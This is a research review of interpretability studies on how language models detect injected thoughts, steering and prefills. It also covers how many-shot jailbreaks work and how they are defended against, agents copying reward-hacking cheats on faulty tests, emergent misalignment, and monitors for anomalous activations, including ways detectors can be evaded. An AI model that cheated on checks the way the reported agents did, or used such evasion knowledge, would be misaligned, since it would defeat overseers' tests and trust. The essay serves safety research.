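Swapping the component and swapping the remainder had similar effects, so the single direction does not explain everything. If it did, swapping the component would have reversed the two groups' results, and swapping the remainder would have done nothing.

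A second test used opposite vectors. Suppose the model reports an injection v whenever its component along a direction d exceeds some positive threshold:

d·v > threshold

If a model detected an injected vector v only when its component along a single direction d exceeded a positive threshold, it couldn't detect both v and −v, because their components have opposite signs. But when Macar and colleagues subtracted one easy concept from another and injected the difference in both directions, the model detected both in 23% of pairs, compared with 3% for hard concepts. The model must therefore be sensitive to several kinds of change, some of them in both directions.

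### Evidence carriers and gates

To see how these signals combine, Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using features people can interpret. They found two groups of features, which they called evidence carriers and gates.

Evidence carriers are most common just after the injection layer. Each becomes more active as an injection in a direction it responds to grows stronger. Some relate to the injected concept, such as features for geological terms when the concept is "granite". Others are generic, including several for interjections and informal transitions. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only modestly.

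Gates are in layers 45 to 61 and push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as an injection grows in either direction. Evidence carriers suppress them.

In an invented example, the gates contribute 6 points towards "no", and the rest of the network contributes 2 towards "yes". Without an injection, "no" leads by 4. Injecting "granite" activates carriers that reduce the gates' contribution to 1, so "yes" leads by 1. Injecting "constellations" could activate different carriers that suppress the same gates, with the same result.

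Several interventions suggest that the model reports an injection mainly because the signal for "no" gets weaker. When Macar and colleagues reset the 200 strongest gates to the activity they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed activity into runs with no injection, the model reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Removing all the evidence carriers for the strongest gate roughly doubled that gate's activity during an injection. By contrast, removing the 200 features that most promoted "yes" had no meaningful effect.

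Identifying an injected concept depends on largely separate components from detecting it. To test identification alone, the researchers prefilled the answer with a statement that the model had detected a thought, then let the model complete the sentence with a concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct identification only from 58% to 46%. Detection was best when the injection came in the middle layers, while identification kept improving as the injection moved towards the end of the network.

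Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, found a similar division in three smaller models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They injected a concept at one of ten labelled words and asked the model to give that word's label or answer "none". They scored the first word of each answer directly, so they needed no judge. The models chose the correct label 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, although the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well.

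Thirty-two attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position, and one or two heads in a later layer affected which position it reported. Zou and colleagues copied the middle-layer heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs from a run with an injection at a different word. The models named the word from the later heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the word from the middle-layer heads' run in 3% to 5%.

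Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head mattered much, and traced detection mainly to MLPs. The two results are compatible because the tasks were different and a group of heads can matter even when no individual head does. But they show only that, in more than one task, detecting whether a disturbance occurred can be separate from identifying what it was or where it occurred. They don't show that the two sets of gates belong to the same circuit.

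### How training changes the reports

The base version of Gemma 3 27B, before its training as an assistant, couldn't detect injections. It reported one on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without.

Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage at which this changes, using OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage. After training on example responses, the model still gave more false alarms than correct detections. False alarms fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable and the rejected one less probable.

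Detection seems to depend on training that compares responses. When the researchers themselves trained the earlier version on preference pairs, its detection rate was 14 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. When they trained it only on the preferred responses, its detection rate was 14 points below its false-alarm rate. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject. The gates also responded much more weakly to injections in the base model, so later training seems to build this part of the circuit. Macar and colleagues did not find out why preference training has this effect.

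Training can also hide the ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and a single direction in their activations has a large influence on refusals. Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they removed the refusal direction and injected concepts at half their main strength:

| Gemma 3 27B | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none |
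|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.8% | 0% |
| Refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The change makes a "no" more informative, though a "yes" becomes less conclusive. Suppose half the trials contain an injection. The normal model's "yes" is almost certain to be right, but its "no" only lowers the chance of an injection to 47%. After the change, a "yes" is right about 90% of the time, and a "no" lowers the chance of an injection to 28%. The gates remained after the change, so they are not simply part of the refusal mechanism.

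The researchers also trained a single vector to add to the model's activations at all times. It raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without causing false alarms. Detection improved even for concepts injected at later layers than the vector, which suggests that the vector mostly amplifies an existing ability. A model's network can therefore register much more than the model usually reports.

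### Models trained to notice steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections directly, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. Qwen 2.5 32B reached the highest detection rate, 95.5%, up from 8% before training, and it named 71% of the concepts correctly. Llama 3 8B reached only 43%. None of the models gave false alarms in the main test.

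The researchers followed the disturbance through the layers of Gemma 2 9B. Vectors for different concepts started out pointing in different directions, but each layer turned the resulting disturbance further towards a common "detection direction". They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. It rose from about 0.2 at layer 28, where the vectors were injected, to about 0.75 at layer 41.

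Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether the turned version of the vector caused the report by predicting that version from the original vector and adding it directly at layer 41. The probability of a report was 0.50, the same as with ordinary steering. Adding the original vector at that layer gave a probability of 0.33, close to the result for random noise.

As in the circuit Macar and colleagues describe, varied disturbances converge on a common signal, but here they do so by gradually rotating rather than by suppressing gates. The evidence against a single direction still stands because it concerns the vectors as injected, which can start out pointing in many directions and all be turned towards one.

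When researchers calculated steering vectors by other methods, the trained model detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, but at most 9% of the rest. It also failed to detect 94% of random vectors, although this is weaker evidence because its training included random vectors as negative examples. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model had learned to recognise a family of directions, not anomalies in general. Someone who knows the training method could avoid detection by choosing a vector that points in a different direction from the training vectors.

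Detecting the steering did not help the models resist it. The researchers steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. The rate rose from 14% to 40% for Gemma 2 9B and from 21% to 35% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

Some of this increase comes from the scoring. Under the strongest steering, 55% of the original Qwen model's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer more often. The training also damaged the models more generally. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83% to 13%, and Qwen complied with 23% of harmful requests without any steering, up from 1%. The experiment shows that a model can learn to report steering without learning to counteract it, but it doesn't show that the ability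 to detect steering makes a model easier to steer.

### Returning to the topic

A model may resist steering even when no one has asked it to look for interference. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B a question about probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

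Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those, or 3.8% of all steered responses. The other four models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted with a better attempt in less than 1% of steered responses. None of the 7,892 unsteered responses contained a restart. The researchers counted only restarts that the model announced, so they would have missed a gradual return to the topic.

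McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in restarting by comparing correct question-answer pairs with pairs whose answers they had shuffled. They found 26 features that responded differently to the two kinds. They first called these off-topic detectors but dropped the name, partly because about half were more active when the answer was on topic. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts by only 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses. Removing random features of similar activity did not reduce successful restarts, so the 26 features do contribute to the behaviour.

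Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a much larger effect, raising restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%. The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but did not raise their success rate.

The text the model has already written can explain most of these restarts, even though they look like a reaction to a disturbed internal state. McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of steered answers and gave them as prefills to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. Its corrections succeeded about 95% of the time, against about 50% under steering. The model can therefore detect the problem by reading its own off-topic text,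 and steering mainly makes the problem harder to correct.

The text after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers had a judge score how relevant steered text was to the question, out of 100. The text scored 8.7 with no opening, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of the same length as the model's correction, and 54.5 after the restart in the original responses. Recent on-topic words therefore account for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the particular words of the correction or from an internal process that opposes the steering, but the researchers can't tell which from this experiment.

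### Recognising words the model did not write

A model may restart after reading off-topic text in its own response, but a person could have written that text and inserted it as a prefill. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could recognise that prefilled words were not their own. They used harmless questions, such as a choice between indie and blockbuster games, to reduce the risk that a model would reject a prefill only because it was harmful. They kept only the questions on which a model gave the same preference for all seven wordings.

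Researchers inserted text, called a prefill, into the output of eight models as unfinished reasoning, the start of an answer, or a complete earlier answer. After the model continued, they asked it whether all its previous words were its own. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did better than chance. The other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, almost never flagged a prefill.

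Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% on inserted reasoning that argued against its preference. This measure averages two rates:

balanced accuracy = (share of prefills flagged + share of genuine text accepted) / 2

Opus never flagged its own text, so the second rate was 100% and the first must have been about 35%. It flagged between 9% and 35% of the other two kinds of insertion. These rates depend heavily on the question, and with the most effective prompts, Opus flagged 95% of the inserted reasoning.

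Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance. Detection and resistance often came apart in Opus:

| Inserted text | Flagged but followed | Resisted but not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of an answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

When another model rewrote the inserted text without changing its argument, the three Claude models flagged it far more often but were hardly any more likely to resist it. Reversing the argument so that it opposed the model's preference affected resistance much more. A model can therefore return to its usual answer without recognising that it didn't write the previous one.

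Some of the detection depended on superficial cues. Users can't write in Claude's real reasoning channel, so the researchers put the inserted reasoning in the visible answer, between tags. When Opus flagged inserted reasoning and explained why, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, chiefly the tags. For prefilled openings, it mostly cited the style. These explanations may not be the real causes, but in a separate test on software tasks, removing hidden formatting tags from the transcripts changed how often models disowned the transcripts.

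Lindsey's experiments provide evidence that models also use their earlier activations. Lindsey prefilled Opus 4.1's answer to an unrelated sentence with the word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that the answer was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while the model read the sentence, it more often accepted the answer as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting a random concept, or injecting "bread" after the answer, did not have the same effect. The model seems to compare the prefilled word with what it had been about to say, much as the off-by-one circuit may compare an expected sum with the actual one.

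### How far the machinery is shared

In the injected-thought task, there is good evidence that different concepts activate different evidence carriers, which suppress common gates. Suppressing these gates weakens the answer "no" when the model is asked about injections. But an agent with a broken lookup service usually is not asked such a question, and nobody has shown that suppressing the gates would change whether it switches services.

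The strongest evidence for wider sharing comes from an experiment in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) that was meant to challenge claims of introspection. In one condition, the researchers used the prompt to tell the model it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B still often reported an injected thought. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama still mostly chose injection, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish manipulated text from altered activations.

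Singh and colleagues conclude that models may be detecting that something is unusual without detecting where it came from. If so, at least one signal responds to both strange text and altered activations. But the experiment measured only the models' answers, and two different circuits could produce the same answer. An instruction to be obsessed with a concept may also put the network in a state similar to the one an injected vector produces. In that case, a detector for that state would respond to both the instruction and the vector, even if it ignored other anomalies.

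Other results suggest separate mechanisms. Opus 4.1 detected injected thoughts best when they were injected about two-thirds of the way through the network, but injections just over halfway through were most effective at making it accept a prefilled word. The trained detector missed unfamiliar kinds of steering vector. In Zou and colleagues' task, models seldom reported the position of a concept when its name was written at one of the ten positions instead of the concept being injected there.

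A better test would expose one model to several kinds of surprise. Researchers could use injected thoughts to find the gates, then reset those gates while the model handled off-by-one sums, a document that contradicts its training, and a tool that stops working. If its responses to all three changed but its ordinary work did not, that would be good evidence of a common mechanism. Until then, the interjection features among the evidence carriers are only a hint that the network reuses some of its machinery for surprise.

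### What this means for steering

Resistance could protect a model from tampering. A model that returns to the topic under steering is harder to hijack through its activations, and one sentence in the prompt made Llama-3.3-70B try to return four times as often. This protection is limited, because anyone who can add a vector to the activations could probably also disable the features that help the model recover. Resistance to prefills may matter more in practice, since an attacker can use a prefill without access to the model's internals. Warning Opus 4.5 that someone might have inserted text raised its resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the kind of insertion. When the text was a complete earlier answer, the warning also made the model move away from text it had actually written in 12% of cases, up from 1%.

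The same resistance could interfere with legitimate corrections, such as when developers steer a model towards truthful answers or away from harmful ones. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model can't tell such steering from an attack. This failure hasn't been demonstrated so far, because their experiments steered models towards irrelevant subjects and didn't test safety corrections.

Some researchers use steering to suppress evaluation awareness, hoping to see how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If the model detects the steering, it has another sign that it is being tested. Models that haven't been trained to detect steering seldom report it unprompted, but removing the refusal direction greatly increases reported detection, so the lack of a report is poor evidence that the network didn't register the steering.

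Prefills cause a similar problem in tests that start with a transcript in which the model appears to have misbehaved, then measure whether it continues. After one such test, Wang and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 about authorship, and it denied writing the earlier turns in 88% of cases. The test had no comparable transcripts that Opus had written itself, so some of those answers may have been a reaction to the bad behaviour. But a model that stops because it recognises someone else's words might still continue misbehaviour it had begun itself, so the test could make it look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues recommend that evaluators measure detection and resistance separately and make prefills more realistic. Examples of the target model's own writing can help, since prefills that imitated Opus's style were harder for it to detect.

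## Whether adversarial demonstrations exploit the way models adapt

A prefill usually replaces a single passage, but an attacker can fill a long prompt with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly. The model may treat these exchanges like the sums that were one too high, and adopt the rule they follow.

This suggests a pessimistic argument. Models have general machinery for learning unexpected rules from examples, and harmful demonstrations can work through the same machinery. If developers block it, models will also lose useful learning, such as picking up a cipher or a company's way of labelling its files. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) wrote more cautiously in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that if the circuits behind such attacks also underlie in-context learning in general, it may be hard to stop the attacks without harming that learning.

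Whether models use the same components to learn from harmful and ordinary examples needs testing, because two behaviours can look alike and depend on different components. Even if the components are the same, preventing harmful examples from working wouldn't necessarily make a model worse at learning from ordinary ones, since it could learn from both and still refuse to act on the harmful ones.

### Demonstrations with false labels

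In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied an early, harmless version of the problem. They gave 11 models up to 40 examples of text classification with consistently wrong labels, such as "negative" for every positive sentence. Accuracy was lower with false labels than with correct ones. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, this gap tended to widen with more examples on most of the 14 datasets. When a task had more than two labels, GPT-J increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied, which indicates that it was following their pattern rather than making random errors out of confusion.

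The researchers then converted the output of intermediate layers into predictions, as in the off-by-one study. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with true and false examples. Beyond a certain depth, accuracy kept rising with true examples but fell with false ones. In GPT-J, this split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The correct answer was often available halfway through the network, and later layers overwrote it.

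To find out which later components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues removed either the attention heads or the MLPs after layer 16. These are GPT-J's average accuracies:

| | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Without the late attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Without the late MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The late heads caused most of the accuracy loss in GPT-J. Removing late heads helped much less in GPT2-XL, where accuracy with false labels rose by four percentage points, and it slightly lowered accuracy in GPT-NeoX.

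Halawi and colleagues next looked for attention heads that attended to the labels of earlier examples in the same class and made those labels more probable. They picked the five strongest using a toy dataset about plants, sports and animals. Removing these five heads from GPT-J narrowed the gap in accuracy between prompts with true examples and prompts with false ones by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, and only slightly reduced accuracy when the examples were true.

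Prompts with true labels are a weak test of what the model loses, so this way of removing bad imitation may do more harm than it appears to. GPT-J can often classify a sentence from what it learned in training, so it may not need the examples. A better test would use a rule that the model can learn only from the prompt, and flipped labels can be such a rule. For example, a company may use "negative" in an unusual sense. The prompt is the same whether the labels are mistakes or a new convention, so a model that can't follow one can't follow the other. This is why Ye and colleagues warned against disabling heads that copy false answers.

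### Hundreds of harmful examples

Anil and colleagues tested whether demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests could override safety training. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five models they compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, answer as a malign personality would.

As the number of examples n grew, the average surprisal of the harmful response fell towards a floor along a power law, the same pattern that underlies the discount in the belief-dynamics equation:

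surprisal = C·n^(−α) + K

In the power law, C sets the initial surprisal, α sets how fast it falls, and K sets its floor. Surprisal on harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions, also followed power laws. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples and needed fewer of them, as we would expect if the attack depends on in-context learning.

The range of subjects in the examples also mattered. Claude 2.0 didn't answer harmful requests about deception when every example was about discrimination, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception itself. On the Bayesian account, examples from one subject fit both "comply on this subject" and "comply with everything", while varied examples rule out the first.

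### Raising the threshold or changing the slope

Ordinary safety training raised the starting surprisal of harmful responses but didn't reduce the exponent α. Training Claude models on attacks with up to ten examples gave the same result. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), states that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

In the earlier example, with b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the belief-dynamics equation put the crossover at 16 examples. A defence that lowers b to −6 delays the crossover to (6/1)² = 36 examples. The attack then needs more than twice as many examples, but it still works if the prompt has room for them. If a different kind of jailbreak in the same prompt raises b from −6 to −5, the crossover falls back to 25. Anil and colleagues found that one such combination made harmful responses more likely at every prompt length they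 tested.

A defence could instead reduce γ, the weight of the evidence that examples provide:

| Invented defence | b | γ | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 1 | 16 |
| Lower starting odds | −6 | 1 | 36 |
| Half the weight | −4 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Lower starting odds and half the weight | −6 | 0.5 | 144 |
| A tenth of the weight | −4 | 0.1 | 1,600 |
| No weight | −4 | 0 | No number is enough |

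Only the last defence removes the threshold, although 1,600 examples may be more than a model's context window can hold. In Anil and colleagues' formula, the last defence corresponds to setting α to zero, which would stop surprisal from falling. In the belief-dynamics equation, α is part of the discount on later examples, so setting it to zero would strengthen the attack. Raising the floor K would also help. If K were 3 for a yes-or-no question, the harmful answer would typically have a probability of no more than about 5%, however many examples the prompt contained.

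Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that training can change how quickly the surprisal of a bad response falls as bad examples are added. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 prompts. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 bad examples and ended in a proper response, and others were ordinary conversations or harmless number sequences to learn from examples. After training, the surprisal of the bad response no longer fell with more examples on three of the four test sets. On the fourth it still fell, and they estimated that the attack would start to work at around 256 examples, which would need about four times the model's context window. The trained model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer legitimate requests than before.

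The two studies may disagree because they trained on attacks of different lengths. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on some attacks as long as their longest tests, which had 48 examples. The flat slope may therefore not hold for much longer prompts. But Ackerman and Panickssery's model lost most of its response to harmful examples and kept its response to harmless ones, so a defence can work without impairing useful learning. The two kinds of learning may still share components, because the model may infer the harmful rule and then suppress it.

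Defences can also work without changing the network. Anil and colleagues added warnings before and after a prompt with 205 harmful examples about deception, which cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Putting demonstrations of refusal at the start cut it only to 54%. The warnings, which plainly stated what was happening, were much more effective than counterexamples, though the researchers didn't measure how they affected ordinary requests. The models they attacked date from 2023, and Anthropic had already added some protections when it announced the results, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models.

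### Repetition without a rule

A model can also reproduce parts of its prompt without inferring any rule. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a sentence or a single word before an unrelated question and measured how the probabilities of possible answers changed. After "Japan is in Asia", models gave "Asia" a higher probability when asked which continent Greece is in. Random words such as "Promotion" also became more probable after appearing in the prompt. Their probabilities usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 and could rise 10- to 100-fold.

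Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment. It only requires that a word has already appeared, whereas copying by induction heads requires a repeated pattern. The text's meaning still has some influence, because false sentences had a stronger effect than true ones. This fits the idea that models give extra weight to unexpected material, but false and true sentences may differ in other ways.

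In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found that 36 of the 1,024 attention heads were behind the effect on questions about capital cities. One prompt falsely stated that Germany's capital is Moscow, then asked for Nigeria's capital. When the heads were switched off, "Berlin" and "Moscow" fell from second and fourth place among the model's likely answers to 53rd and 68th. The model's accuracy on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation fell by no more than about three percentage points, even when it had to learn from examples. Different kinds of question involved different sets of heads, from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company behind a product, so there was no single set for developers to remove.

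*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to whole sentences and reports that they influence both factual answers and expressed opinions. It also notes that the original finding about heads comes from one model.

A prompt with hundreds of harmful examples repeats many words and phrases, so entrainment could account for part of its effect, but it can't account for all of it. Bigelow and colleagues balanced "yes" and "no" answers in their persona experiments, so repeating a word wouldn't have helped. Anil and colleagues' examples about discrimination repeatedly showed an assistant complying, but the effect didn't carry over to deception. Entrainment also often changes probabilities without changing the answer. In Niu and colleagues' test on capitals, the correct city was still the most probable answer on average when the prompt contained a distraction.

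### From narrow examples to broad misbehaviour

Bad examples can also affect behaviour far outside their subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the examples mattered more than the code.

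*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains this as the activation of a persona the model already contains. The researchers found a small set of directions in the activations shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misalignment at rates of up to 45.4%. Removing them from the weight updates instead made almost no difference, which suggests that the persona affects behaviour through the activations.

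Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and demonstrations in a prompt don't, but if the persona exists before fine-tuning, a prompt might activate it too. Bigelow and colleagues' results support part of this idea, since both examples and steering vectors made models answer as a psychopath would. But their examples and test questions concerned the same persona, so the results don't show that narrow examples affect unrelated behaviour. The discrimination examples didn't even affect answers about another kind of harm, which is evidence that such effects don't spread easily.

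Researchers could test the connection by putting insecure code in a prompt and removing the persona directions while the model reads it. If the prompt caused broad misbehaviour only when those directions were present, examples in a prompt and examples in training would share at least that part of the mechanism.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad demonstrations can arise without an attacker. Suppose several agents filling in postcodes share a log, and one of them invents postcodes for the rows that failed. If an automatic check accepts anything in the right format, the log now contains an example of cheating that passed the check.

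Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a similar situation with programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with each submission labelled as accepted or rejected. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna.

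When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code, so they weren't copying text.

The first accepted cheat had most of the effect. With no cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time. One accepted cheat raised this to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. In log odds, the first cheat added 4.1 and the next two together added only 0.9. The effect of many-shot jailbreaks builds up over hundreds of examples, but here the agents seem to have learned most of what they could from a single example.

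An accepted cheat could show that cheating is allowed, or it could show how to do it. Several results support the idea of permission:

- Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading a sentence stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68.
- A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, and that the cheater had been penalised, reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.
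- When the cheat stayed the same, agents were much more likely to copy it if it was labelled as accepted than if it was rejected, reversed or unlabelled.

Permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Showing agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. These results fit the idea that the agents learned a method. But 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest code that had failed, compared with none of those who saw an empty record, so agents can also start cheating without seeing a cheat.

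The cheating carried over to a second problem, but mainly within the same conversation. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. One would expect this from in-context learning, since the models' weights didn't change and the new agent could no longer see most of the evidence.

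Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After a teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 82% of agents copied an accepted cheat, compared with 20% for an unlabelled one. Vaid recommends running hidden tests and giving the team any warnings before the system accepts work.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was also among the more accurate models at using evidence from the prompt in the coin-toss experiments, so a model can be good at learning from its context without imitating every successful example. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, though, and cites a study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

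Cheating has spread similarly outside controlled comparisons. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent proofs. But such cases don't show how much the examples influenced the agents. In one incident described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents were unlikely to find the message board where others shared exploits unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's main comparisons avoid this problem because the experimenter decided what each agent would see.

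### Similar curves and shared components

The strongest behavioural evidence for a shared mechanism is that learning from harmful demonstrations and learning from harmless ones both follow power laws. Anil and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the mechanisms are related. But they also analysed a simplified model of induction heads and found two distinct mechanisms that both produce power laws. Similar curves therefore can't establish that the same components are involved, and researchers have to intervene on the components to find out.

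The interventions so far suggest that in-context learning relies on more than one mechanism. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that function-vector heads, which carry a task from the examples to a new question, drive learning from a few examples, and that few of them are also induction heads. Halawi and colleagues chose the five heads they removed because those heads behaved like induction heads. That may be one reason removing them did so little damage when the examples were true.

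In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), removing selected attention heads reduced compliance with harmful requests and left most harmless instruction-following intact. Turning the heads down instead of removing them had weak and inconsistent effects. However, the attacks tested wrapped a harmful request in misleading text and didn't rely on demonstrations. The harmless tasks also didn't test whether the model could still learn a new rule.

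None of these experiments directly compares harmless rule learning with harmful imitation. Researchers could find the heads that one model needs for off-by-one sums, remove them, and check whether harmful demonstrations still have an effect. They could then remove the heads behind harmful imitation instead and check whether the model can still learn the sums. The two abilities would share components if each removal damaged both, and would be largely separate if each removal damaged only the ability it targeted. The researchers would also have to check that the model still understood ordinary requests, because a model that can't understand questions would also give fewer harmful answers.

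## Whether surprise gives overseers something to monitor

Developers who can't stop a model from picking up bad rules from its prompt may still be able to detect that it has met something unusual. A monitor is a program that computes a score while a model works and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm might pause an agent or send a conversation to a person for review. Four kinds of signal could supply the score:

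| Signal | What goes in | What the monitor computes | What raises an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the input | The text the model reads | Average surprisal per token | Improbable wording | Harmful requests in ordinary words |
| Activations | The model's internal state at one moment | Distance from its states on trusted cases | An unfamiliar state | Harm that leaves the state looking familiar |
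| Change in activations | The model's states at two or more moments | Size or direction of the change | Large movement, or movement like that in known attacks | Attacks that cause little movement or an unfamiliar kind |
| The model's statements | Its answers and written reasoning | Whether the text describes something as wrong or unexpected | A mention of a problem | Anything the model doesn't mention |

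### Surprisal filters

Filters of this kind usually use perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal in bits. An average of 4 bits gives a perplexity of 16, as if the model were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens each time. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes two versions of the filter, one that compares the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold and one that checks the prompt in chunks.

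Checking a prompt's perplexity in chunks helps when the strange text is short. Suppose 980 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt average 4 bits of surprise each, and the other 20 are gibberish that averages 14 bits. The whole prompt then averages 4.2 bits per token, which raises its perplexity only from 16 to about 18. A chunk containing just the gibberish has a perplexity of 16,384.

Neither version detects harmful messages written in ordinary words. "Please send the March payment to the new account below" has low surprisal whether a supplier or a thief wrote it, because surprisal depends on how probable the words are, not on what happens if an agent obeys them. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 fluent prompts at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the prompts were successful attacks. A harmless protein sequence or list of serial numbers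 can also have very high surprisal.

Surprisal also falls with repetition, as it did in the postcode example and in many-shot attacks. A monitor that checks only the latest surprisal can therefore stop raising alarms even as evidence of a problem builds up. For the postcode agent, a simple program that counts "no match" results would work better, because it would find about 2 in every 20 rows while the service works and about 18 after it breaks.

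### Comparing activations with trusted cases

A model can also give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. The model usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will stay in the vault. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. Because the output is the same, a monitor has to examine the computation behind it to tell the two cases apart.

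Mechanistic anomaly detection is an attempt to find such cases without fully understanding the model's computation. It looks for unusual processing rather than unusual input because, as ARC points out, a model may process a strange input normally or an ordinary input abnormally. But ARC didn't have a precise definition of a "reason", so experimenters use a rougher test. They record a model's activations on cases they trust and measure how much its activations on new cases differ.

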